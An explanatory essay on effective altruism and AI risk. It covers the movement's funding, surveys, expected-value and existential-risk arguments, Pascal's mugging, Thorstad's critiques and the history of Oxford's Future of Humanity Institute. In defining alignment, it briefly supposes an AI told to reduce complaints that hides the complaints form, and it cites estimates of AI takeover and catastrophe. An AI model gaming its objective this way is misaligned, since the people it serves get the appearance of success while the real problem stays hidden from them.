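# Effective Altruism, AI Risk and the Paperclip and Basilisk Thought Experiments

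## What is effective altruism, and who in it worries about AI?

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and social movement whose followers use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The name dates from 2011, though some of the ideas and organisations are older. Effective altruists pay for malaria nets, campaign for better conditions on chicken farms and prepare for pandemics. Many also work on the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, a concern that outsiders tend to know through two stories. One is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined machine that turns the world into paperclips because its only final goal is to make them. The other is Roko's basilisk, an imagined future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist but did not help build it.

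### The child in the pond

According to *Getting Good* (Levov, 2026), most effective altruists trace their intellectual heritage to "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", a 1972 essay by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, published during a famine in Bangladesh. Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Almost everyone agrees that he should wade in, even though it would muddy his clothes. Singer offers a principle that would explain this judgement: if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it. The same principle applies to famine relief, so it implies that comfortable people ought to donate far more than they do.

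Philosophers use thought experiments because an invented case can leave out the complications of a real one, such as how deep the water is or whether somebody else is nearer, so that one feature can change while the rest stay fixed. Here that feature is distance. Anyone who would save the child but not send the money has to name a morally important difference between the two cases or give up one of the judgements. The difference Levov first named, on hearing the parable at a college talk, was that the person halfway across the world was a stranger with whom Levov had no connection. The argument is then about whether connection matters.

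An invented case can't supply facts, though. The pond example doesn't show whether a particular charity saves lives, or at what cost. Similarly, imagining an AI can help test whether an argument is coherent, but estimating how likely such a machine is to ever exist requires other evidence.

### Putting a price on doing good

Several organisations grew up around the question of price. The first was the charity evaluator GiveWell, founded in 2007. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles American donors and campaign groups, lists Elie Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky among GiveWell's founders. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Beatrice Nolan and Forlini, 2026) dates the movement proper to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective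 charities. 80,000 Hours gives career advice and is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. EA has no leader. The Centre for Effective Altruism supports the movement without directing it, as the news agency AFP explained in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

The biggest donor in EA circles is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna launched it in 2011, and most of the $7 billion it has given away came from their fortune, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. It is hard to say whether it belongs to the movement. Its head, Alexander Berger, told Smith that the EA label carries "a lot of baggage" and that many of the staff come from outside EA, but he called the movement's original goal "pretty core"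 to the work.

Coefficient Giving's rule for global health grants is a good example of how effective altruists compare causes. According to *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), each dollar has to create as much value as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. For health programmes, this means gaining a year of healthy life for $100. Suppose one clinic can add a healthy year for $80 and another for $400. Both are cheap by the standards of a rich country, but only the first qualifies, because the same money would buy five times as much health there as at the second.

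If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, as economists often assume, giving a dollar to someone who lives on $500 a year does 100 times as much good as giving it to someone who lives on $50,000. Such a gift still falls short of the bar by a factor of ten.

The rule rests partly on a value judgement, though at least a visible one. Its two halves together imply that a year of healthy life is worth as much as giving $100,000 to someone earning $50,000, and no trial could establish that. The bar also depends on how much money is available. Coefficient halved it in July 2026 because it expected much more philanthropic funding in the coming years, and GiveWell cut its own threshold from 8 to 6 times its benchmark. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) links that cut to perhaps $90 million of additional grants this year.

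Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, credits donors who follow evaluators such as GiveWell with sending $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives. Both the number of lives and the resulting cost of roughly $4,100 a life are estimates.

### Five terms

Effective altruists can draw on trials when they assess malaria nets, but not when they assess disasters that have never happened. They discuss such disasters using a few concepts that outsiders rarely encounter.

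Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A project that is certain to save 50 lives has an expected value of 50 lives. One with a 1% chance of saving 10,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 lives, so it ranks higher by expected value. Berger gave Smith a similar reason for Coefficient's early interest in AI: "It's a low probability, but a really big outcome".

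An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A virus that killed everyone would qualify, as would a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if it killed no one. A war that killed millions but left the survivors able to rebuild would not qualify.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. A longtermist might choose to slightly reduce the chance of human extinction rather than relieve much suffering today, since far more people may live in the future than are alive now.

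A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including physics, novel writing and military strategy. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess doesn't count, because it can only play chess.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. In a minor example of misalignment, a company tells a system to reduce the number of complaints, and the system hides the complaints form.

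### Four groups, often taken for one

News reports about AI "doomers" (a mostly hostile word for people who think AI is likely to cause a catastrophe) tend to treat effective altruists, rationalists, longtermists and AI safety researchers as one group. The four groups share friends, funders and some history, but many people belong to one and not another.

Abi Olvera is an effective altruist of the older type, attracted to the movement by people who took global poverty as seriously as Olvera did. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) describes reading a book on EA and, months later, booking a flight from a diplomatic posting in west Africa to the movement's 2017 conference in California. Other effective altruists research insect feelings or scenarios of permanent suffering, but this work does not appeal to Olvera.

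The rationalist community is the network around LessWrong, a forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. The forum is about reasoning better, including how to use probability and evidence and avoid biases, and dangerous AI is a major topic there. Rationalists don't have to give money away, and in a 2016 survey of LessWrong users, 664 of 3,060 respondents (21.7%) called themselves effective altruists. LessWrong has also become a less common way into EA. In a 2014 survey, 31% of the effective altruists who responded had first heard of the movement there, compared with 8.2% in 2020. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the paperclip maximizer famous, and a LessWrong user called Roko posted the basilisk in July 2010, but no EA organisation invented either thought experiment.

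Longtermism has many supporters in EA but has never won over the whole movement. The forum post *key takeaways from our ea and alignment research surveys* describes its sample of effective altruists as lukewarm about it. In the movement's own 2024 survey, respondents were on average neutral about the claim that effects on the very long-term future matter most when doing good, but they were split into two camps. People can also worry about AI without being longtermists, since someone who expects dangerous systems within ten years can fear for people who are already alive. In practice, though, the two views go together. Respondents who gave AI a high priority wanted almost twice as large a share of resources to go to longtermist causes.

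AI safety researchers don't need to hold any moral theory to do their job. Olvera writes that many now enter the field because they care about AI and not because of EA, and that the field has its own training programmes. The people Olvera knows work on computer chips, cybersecurity, export controls and the inner workings of models. Researchers disagree about the odds of disaster. One wing thinks AI is more likely than not to wipe out humanity, which is the position of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. MacAskill, a founder of EA, found the book and its arguments disappointing. Olvera calls this wing a loud minority, which may well be right, but Olvera is judging from personal acquaintance rather than a count.

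It can be hard to tell where an individual stands in relation to effective altruism. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) says that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was an early taker of the Giving What We Can pledge, while still a student. eNCA reported that he now keeps his distance from the movement.

### Who effective altruists are and what they put first

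The most recent survey of the movement, from 2024, drew 2,078 respondents. Nolan and Forlini use it to describe a group that is 68.8% male, 75% white and 32.4 years old on average. The group is also highly educated. About 30% of the respondents who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25. About 70% placed themselves on the left or centre-left and 4.5% on the right, while 7.3% were libertarians. A quarter were vegan. The share whose main strategy was "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate, rose from 10.2% in 2022 to 15% in 2024.

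About 1,850 of them also rated causes. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Ballan's summary of the analysis by Julie Pedersen and David Moss, reports that AI risks and global health and poverty tied for first place. Around 70% of respondents made each a top or near-top priority, with 35% calling AI a top priority and 30% global health. Biosecurity (protection against pandemics and biological weapons) and animal welfare came next, and mental health and climate change ranked lower. In 2015, when respondents first rated causes this way, global health had led clearly.

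Although the overall result was a tie, preferences differed by how engaged respondents were in the movement. Those who described themselves as highly engaged would give 38.9% of EA's resources to longtermist causes and 29.6% to people alive today. Less engaged respondents would give 29.7% to longtermist causes and 45.8% to people alive today.

This matters for reading the results because nobody knows the movement's true make-up and anyone can choose to answer the survey. The survey team suspects that less engaged people are less likely to take part. If so, the ranking overstates how much priority AI gets among everyone who feels some attachment to EA, and better reflects the views of people who work in its organisations. Responses also fell by roughly 40% between 2022 and 2024. The answers are now two years old, and AI has advanced a lot since then.

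### Where the money goes

In November 2026 Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis in EA. But he added, in the report carried by eNCA, that for many years "global health and development gets much more money than AI".

The best figures for testing this come from Lucas Moore of Giving What We Can, who collects data from more than 70 organisations that direct donations according to EA principles. These organisations directed about $2 billion in 2025.

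| 2025, from Moore | All organisations | Coefficient Giving | GiveWell | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money moved | ~$2 billion | ~$1 billion | ~$490 million | ~$490 million |
| Global health | ~50% | ~35% | 100% | ~40% |
| Global catastrophic risks | ~30% | ~50% | none | ~20% |
| Animal welfare | ~10% | ~10% | none | ~10% |
| Climate change | ~5% | not listed | none | ~20% |

Global health thus received about $1 billion, and all catastrophic risks, including pandemics and other dangers besides AI, received about $600 million. Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million to AI safety in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), so the total for AI was probably between $350 million and $550 million. Global health got two to three times as much, so Robinson is right about 2025.

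However, global health's lead depends heavily on GiveWell, which funds only that cause. Within Coefficient, funding for the two causes was already equal in 2025, at about $350 million each.

The claim looks much weaker for 2026. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety this year. It has also promised $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations, and if GiveWell's other donors repeat their 2025 giving, the total for global health will reach about $1.5 billion, plus whatever Coefficient spends on health elsewhere. That is still more than AI safety would get, though hardly "much more", and the gap may be very small if one counts grants actually made, because GiveWell expects to grant only around $1 billion in 2026, including Coefficient's money. Coefficient also describes its promise to GiveWell as a one-off surge, although *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing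 Giving* (2026) commits it to faster spending across its whole health portfolio through 2027.

All these sums are less certain than they look. Moore calls the split by cause rough, and made it with the help of an AI model. A forum post, *historical ea funding data 2025 update*, first reported a steady decline in funding since 2022, but its author withdrew that finding after readers supplied missing data. Better records won't settle whose donations to count. One commenter on the post noted that many donors who pay for well-tested health programmes have never thought of themselves as effective altruists, and the totals change a great deal depending on whether they are included.

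Jacob Davis also criticizes the spending in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), arguing that the movement's circle of concern increasingly ends at other effective altruists. This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 split if it is meant to describe all EA money. Coefficient Giving (2026) and GiveWell jointly announced Coefficient's largest grant ever, $276 million for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The criticism is stronger for AI, where grants largely pay for computing and the salaries of researchers, many of whom came to the field through EA.

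## Why did effective altruists come to rank AI among the most important problems?

Effective altruists usually compare causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability. Scale is how much is at stake, neglectedness is how little other people are doing about the problem, and tractability is how far extra work would reduce it. Neglectedness matters because the first people to work on a problem can pick the easiest useful projects, so an extra dollar tends to do more in an empty field than in a crowded one. For AI, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

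1. Advanced AI has some chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for instance because a very capable system pursues a goal nobody meant it to have, as in the paperclip story.
2. The catastrophe would kill or permanently disempower billions of people, and might prevent all future generations from living.
3. Few people are trying to prevent it, compared with what is at stake.
4. Extra money and work can lower the probability by a usable amount.
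5. The expected value of that work is the size of the loss multiplied by the reduction in its probability.
6. A dollar spent on reducing AI risk therefore has a high expected value, possibly higher than a dollar spent on anything else.

The claim that AI risk was neglected was easy to check in 2015. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each had an annual budget of about $1 million. Elon Musk had also given the Future of Life Institute $10 million to pass on to researchers. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says its staff looked into the topic because the stakes seemed high and philanthropists seemed to be paying little attention. They first tried to work out why mainstream computer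 scientists had not engaged much with the arguments.

Neglect is a weaker argument now. Coefficient alone expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety this year, over eighty times those three sums combined. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, which covers a February 2026 poll and attendees' memos for a summit on existential risk, describes broad agreement that the field is short of talent rather than money. An extra dollar probably buys less than it did in 2015. But the movement's career advisers still put AI first. In September 2026, 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* ranked loss of control over AI first among seven core problems and global health sixth.

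### Counting everyone who might ever live

80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* points out that a civilisation can solve its other problems only if it survives. In his 2013 article *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom tried to quantify this. He starts with the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see the biggest difference between peace and the war with survivors. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because the survivors could have descendants for another billion years.

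Bostrom supposes that Earth can support a billion people throughout those billion years. That makes 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. A millionth of a percentage point is 10⁻⁸, a change in risk far too small for anyone to detect. Lowering the risk of extinction by that much would be worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ expected lives, or 100 million.

This is Bostrom's conservative scenario. If our descendants settle other star systems and run minds on computers, he puts the potential at 10⁵² lives or more. He then gives that figure only a 1% chance of being right and concludes that lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times a billion lives (10²⁰). The multiplication (0.01 × 10⁵² × 10⁻²⁰) comes to 10³⁰, so his figure is too low by a factor of ten billion. An error that large would ruin a calculation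 about malaria nets, but it makes no difference to the conclusion here, which is a reason to be uneasy about the method.

Bostrom says his calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts the same whenever it takes place and whether or not the person exists yet. Someone who thinks we have no duty to bring happy people into existence will reject the second assumption and so won't count most of the 10¹⁶ lives. Bostrom advises maximising the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe, but only as a rule of thumb, since there are other moral ends.

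### Counting only people alive now

Effective altruists can argue for prioritizing AI without counting future people. Suppose that $1 billion lowers the probability that AI kills everyone by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 800,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* estimates that, for grants made in 2022–2024, the average cost of saving a life ranged from $3,500 for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for malaria nets. On these numbers, money spent on AI safety would save about three to four times as many lives in expectation.

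But the 0.01 is an assumption, and the result depends entirely on it:

| Assumed cut in risk from $1 billion | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 0.003 percentage points | 240,000 | about $4,200 |
| 0.001 percentage points | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 0.0001 percentage points | 8,000 | $125,000 |

If the effect is a hundred times smaller, saving a life costs $125,000, and GiveWell's charities do 23 to 36 times as much good per dollar. The two causes break even if a year of AI safety grants on Coefficient's current scale lowers the risk by around 0.003 percentage points, or 3 in 100,000. A donor comparing them therefore has to judge whether the grants lower it by more or less than that, though nobody can measure a change that small.

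Several refinements shift the result by less than that uncertainty. Malaria mostly kills children under five, who have more years ahead of them than the average person, so a comparison in years of life would favour the nets. An AI catastrophe might also leave many people alive. A commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that an AI takeover would kill around half of the people then living, in expectation, with about a 25% chance of extinction. If the $1 billion lowers the risk of such a takeover, rather than the risk of everyone dying, the cost per life doubles to $2,500. However, GiveWell has lowered its threshold since making those grants, so the next life it saves will probably cost more than the average.

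### Pascal's mugging

In the philosophical puzzle known as Pascal's mugging, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with far more money. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger keeps raising the offer and points out that however unlikely Pascal thinks repayment is, some reward is big enough to make the deal worthwhile. If Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the mugger can grant him a quadrillion extra days of happy life, handing over the wallet gains him 10¹⁵ × 10⁻¹² = 1,000 days in expectation. Pascal hands it over, and the mugger can use the same argument on him again.

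Yudkowsky named the problem in 2007, and Bostrom later wrote it up as a dialogue. There is no agreed solution. One proposal is to cap how much value any outcome can have, which implies that beyond some point extra lives barely matter. Another is to treat larger promises as less likely to be true, since a stranger who offers a quadrillion days is less credible than one who offers ten. Yudkowsky worried that a strict rule like this would force people to ignore even excellent evidence that they could affect a vast number of others.

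Dylan Matthews, a journalist who supports effective altruism, thought he heard the mugger's argument at the movement's 2015 conference at Google. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021), a blog post, excerpts his report for Vox. Matthews says that when he asked about AI and poverty, people commonly replied that even a minuscule chance of reducing AI risk "still trumps global poverty", because 10⁵² future people might depend on it. He answered that, by the same logic, you should pay a wizard who says that humanity will go extinct unless you give him $10 for a spell.

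Matthews's second complaint, which Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) quotes at length, is harder to answer. He did not believe that anyone understood the risk of extinction well enough to tell how much a donation would reduce it. A $1,000 donation to MIRI might lower the risk by about 10⁻¹⁷, which with 10⁵² future lives would save 10³⁵ of them in expectation. Or it might lower the risk by a number with more than sixty zeros after the decimal point, and save a tiny fraction of one life.

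Scott Alexander, who wrote the Slate Star Codex post, replied that the smaller number is absurd. To get a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁵, he had to imagine a researcher who has won the lottery twice and who, on the day of a tied Trump–Sanders election, is sucked up by a tornado, hit by a meteorite and blown up by terrorists in quick succession. Alexander is right that a research grant is more likely to help than that, but this only rules out absurdly small figures. In the calculation with people alive now, whether AI beats malaria nets depends on whether the probability is 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁶ per billion dollars, and his example doesn't help us choose between them. He gave less than a third of his donations to charities working on existential risk, and said that he couldn't justify the limit.

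Ryan Carey's *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* argues that the risk isn't tiny, which is the reply most effective altruists would give today. Matthews had wondered whether human-level AI is possible, whether intelligence would be enough to give a machine power over people, and whether AI might remain a tool. Carey thought these were reasons for uncertainty, and that someone who is uncertain should put the odds nearer to 50% than to one in a quadrillion. He also pointed out that MIRI had rejected Pascal-style reasoning years before. But another conference-goer supported Matthews's account, commenting under the post that people at the conference did argue this way. Carey agreed that they should probably stop.

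### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

Informed estimates have become much easier to find since 2015. In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran one of the largest surveys, questioning 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the result for the 1,321 who answered the survey's most general question about extinction. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament that brought together specialists in different risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

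The latest forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their separate probabilities for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The tournament and the panel both define a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

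| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.1% |
| Panel experts, 2026, slow progress | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026, rapid progress | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 10% |
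| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |

The panel's estimates for earlier dates are lower. The experts put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. For 2050, the corresponding figures are 1% and 5%. If progress is rapid, they attribute about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI.

Estimates varied widely around these medians. The AI researchers' mean was 16.2%, more than three times their median, because a minority gave very high answers. The 59 safety leaders' answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. The spread was even wider in the 2022 tournament. A commenter on the safety leaders' survey calculated that, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of tournament participants put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between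 about one in a million and 37%.

Named individuals disagree just as much. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy (99.9%), Geoffrey Hinton (10–20%) and Yann LeCun (below 0.01%). Some of the most alarming recent figures come from people at AI companies. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

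There are good reasons not to average these numbers. People use "doom" for extinction, for lasting loss of control, or for both, and one of the safety leaders put extinction itself below 10% while seeing a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that its respondents' answers change with apparently unimportant differences in how a question is framed. Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. The safety leaders were at a summit for people who already work on existential risk, and one commenter thought that the guests represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. At a public event at Harvard, the audience's average estimate was 50.5% before anyone had spoken. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a poll of 241 AI models, but these models learned from human writing, so their answers are hardly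 independent evidence.

Superforecasters were much less worried than specialists in 2022, and it isn't clear whom to trust. Specialists know more about AI but may have entered the field because it frightened them. Superforecasters have a better forecasting record, but it comes from questions that resolve within a few years. Still, almost all of these estimates are far higher than the probabilities in Matthews's examples. If the risk is a few per cent, or even a tenth of that, people can worry about AI for the same ordinary reasons they worry about pandemics.

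### How much does a donation change?

A high estimate of the risk doesn't resolve Matthews's complaint about the $1,000 donation, because a donation's value depends on how much it reduces the risk. If astronomers discovered a comet certain to destroy Earth, and nobody could deflect it, a donation to deflect it would be worth nothing. Similarly, if the risk from AI is 10%, no amount of money could remove more than that, but a donor would still need to estimate how much of it the next billion dollars would remove.

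A higher starting risk makes the assumed effect easier to believe. Lowering a 10% risk by 0.01 percentage points removes a thousandth of it, which sounds modest for a billion dollars. If the risk is only 0.1%, the same reduction removes a tenth of it.

*A response to Matthews on AI Risk* tries to show that a tiny probability of success for each person isn't a problem in itself, using a comparison by Rob Wiblin, a speaker at the 2015 conference. Someone who volunteers for a US presidential campaign has between one chance in 100,000 and one in 10 million of swinging the result, but nobody calls campaigning a Pascal's mugging. On the optimistic assumption that $1 billion reduces the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, a $1,000 donor has one chance in ten billion of preventing extinction, but saves 0.8 lives in expectation because 8 billion people would benefit.

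However, the volunteer's odds come from vote totals and past elections, and there are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a donor's odds. Votes also certainly decide elections, whereas it is possible that no research programme will matter. When a commenter asked Carey for evidence of a credible chance to change the outcome, he admitted that this was harder. He listed some theoretical results, a popular book, millions in donations, the support of dozens of AI experts and meetings with the British and German governments, but conceded that none of it yet showed how to make AI safe. He hoped that a young and growing field had a fair chance of finding a way.

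Money could also do harm. Matthews suspected that the obvious way to work on the problem was to do more AI research, which might bring the danger closer. Carey answered that people can also work on policy, forecasting and strategy, and that it would be odd if all of these made things worse. That would be odd, but a donor also needs the good projects to outweigh the bad ones by enough to reach something like 0.003 percentage points per billion dollars, and the estimates of catastrophe don't measure that. So the reply defeats the charge of Pascal's mugging but leaves Matthews's doubt about precision mostly intact.

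### Thorstad's objections

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) grants that future lives count fully and that their value adds up, but argues that Bostrom and others do the sum wrongly. He disputes the idea that precision hardly matters because 10¹⁶ future lives would make even a minute effect worthwhile.

When Bostrom multiplies 10¹⁶ by 10⁻⁸, he in effect assumes that if humanity escapes one catastrophe, it will survive for a billion years. But something else could wipe it out in any later century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so if the risk in each century is r, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − r)^10,000,000. For that chance to be even 10⁻⁸, r has to be below about two in a million. Many longtermists put the risk for the present century at 15–20%.

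In a simple model from Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, the risk stays at r in every century and each century contains v lives. Lowering this century's risk by an amount f is then worth f × v / r lives. With Bostrom's billion people per century, a reduction of 10⁻⁸ and a constant risk of 20%, that comes to 10⁻⁸ × 10⁹ / 0.2 = 50 lives instead of 100 million. If the risk is 1% per century, it comes to 1,000 lives.

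Oddly, this means that the more dangerous someone thinks the world is, the less value they should see in preventing extinction by AI, since a humanity that survives AI will probably soon die of something else. Counting future people still multiplies the value of preventing extinction in this model by 1/r, which is five if the risk is 20% per century and a hundred if it is 1%. The larger factor would bring the cost of saving a life in the table above back down from $125,000 to $1,250. Both factors are far smaller than the millionfold increase that Bostrom's figures suggest.

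Thorstad tests the point on a published estimate for a $250 billion programme against biological threats. The most favourable version of the estimate puts the cost at $0.125 to $5 per year of life saved. If humanity also faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, the cost rises to $50 to $200. It rises further, to $250 to $1,000, if the programme lowers the biological risk only in this century. Thorstad's benchmark for good global health work is about $100.

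Thorstad's other correction is to the number of future people. Birth rates are falling almost everywhere, and the demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ is more than 300,000 times larger. Thorstad accepts that the projection could be wrong, and it runs centuries past the point where anyone can say much about birth rates. So he also tries a far more optimistic model by Christian Tarsney, in which humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, a long-term project beats global health only if the risk of extinction is below about 1.3% per century. When Thorstad assumes that each colony takes a thousand years to fill up before it sends out settlers, the limit drops to about 0.15%.

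Longtermists can rescue the astronomical numbers if we live in what Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will fall to a very low level and stay there. *High risk, low reward* works out the value of an action that removes a tenth of this century's risk, when the risk is 20% per century until the perils end. The unit is the value of one century of human life:

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
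|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who faces the same odds every day for a year. The first person should do a great deal to survive the weekend, but the second is almost sure to die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left. Muñoz Morán has since extended the model in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* to include more complicated patterns of risk and effects that last for different lengths of time.

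Thorstad doubts that the perils will end in the required way. Sagan and Toby Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but neither explained how wisdom would make extinction thousands of times less likely. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has a more precise argument, that richer societies will choose to spend more on safety. In his model, however, danger comes from consumption, whereas most people who fear extinction see the danger in new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend their money optimally, which they rarely do when the benefits go to other countries and later generations.

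Thorstad notes in a footnote that AI itself might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. This possibility matters most here, but he sets it aside as too big for one article. Many effective altruists who rank AI first believe something like it. They think a well-aligned superintelligence could protect humanity from pandemics, wars and later technologies, so they see AI as both the greatest danger and the way out of the others. If they are right, his objections lose most of their force against prioritising AI, though not against work on asteroids or pathogens.

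Effective altruists also don't have to be sure that near-zero risk is achievable. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a post on the EA Forum, supposes in its main example that there is only a 10% chance that it is, and only a 10% chance that nothing else kills humanity first. Together, these assumptions reduce the value of preventing extinction by a factor of 100. Bostrom's 100 million expected lives would become a million, which is still a lot for a reduction of a millionth of a percentage point. A 10% chance is also far higher than the odds Pascal gives the mugger. The post is less convincing when it adds that the future might hold infinite value because, as one commenter replied, every possible action would then have infinite expected value, leaving no way to choose between them.

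Another commenter accepted that the main reply might work but pointed out that it adds a large assumption to the original argument. Besides believing that AI is dangerous and that the future could be long, one must believe that the same technology, in the right hands, could remove almost every other threat for millions of years. People who don't expect superintelligence have no reason to grant that.

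## What did effective altruists do to make AI risk a field?

At the start of this century, hardly anyone worked full time on the risk from AI. Effective altruists later supplied much of the money and many of the people that turned the study of that risk into a field, but they got the idea from a small group of futurists who had been arguing by email in the 1990s.

### From a mailing list to Oxford

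The Extropians were an online community of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to radically improve human bodies and minds. Ough writes in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that Bostrom joined them in the 1990s. Yudkowsky was also a member, and the two often corresponded.

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build an advanced AI, according to Burden's *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023). He thought that programmers could control a self-improving machine if they first made it "Friendly", meaning benevolent towards humanity. The institute later stopped trying to bring about advanced AI and turned to its dangers, though Burden can't date the change exactly. In 2012 it renamed itself MIRI.

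Bostrom took the subject into a university. In 2005 the IT entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it paid for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom ran, and was enough to employ a few people for three years. They began mostly with the ethics of human enhancement, and a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited ranged over asteroids, nuclear war, totalitarianism and nanotechnology. As machine learning picked up in the early 2010s, he started writing another book on catastrophic risks, and the chapter on AI grew until it became the whole book. It was published as *Superintelligence* in 2014 and praised by Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman, who later ran OpenAI.

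FHI mattered partly because its staff had no teaching duties and, over time, less and less pressure to publish in journals. After periods there, Paul Christiano and Jan Leike helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's judgements of its answers. Ough notes that every major language model now relies on it. Katja Grace and others at FHI began the project that became AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The network that warned of AI risk therefore also produced the best-known evidence that ordinary researchers are worried, although most of the survey's respondents came from outside that network.

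The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed in April 2024. In its closing statement, it blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" from Oxford's philosophy faculty, which had frozen the institute's hiring in late 2020. Getting one small grant into FHI's account had taken 308 emails, a quantity that an FHI administrator jokingly named the "Oxford". But a former senior staff member said on the EA Forum that FHI had also seriously harmed itself by being uncooperative. In January 2023 Bostrom made matters worse by publishing, with an apology, a racist email he had sent to the Extropians in 1996.

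### Was AI there from the start?

Toby Ord, a founder of Giving What We Can, was one of Bostrom's first recruits at FHI. He was already working there in 2009, two years before effective altruism had a name, when he and MacAskill met and spent five hours discussing how much people should give and to whom.

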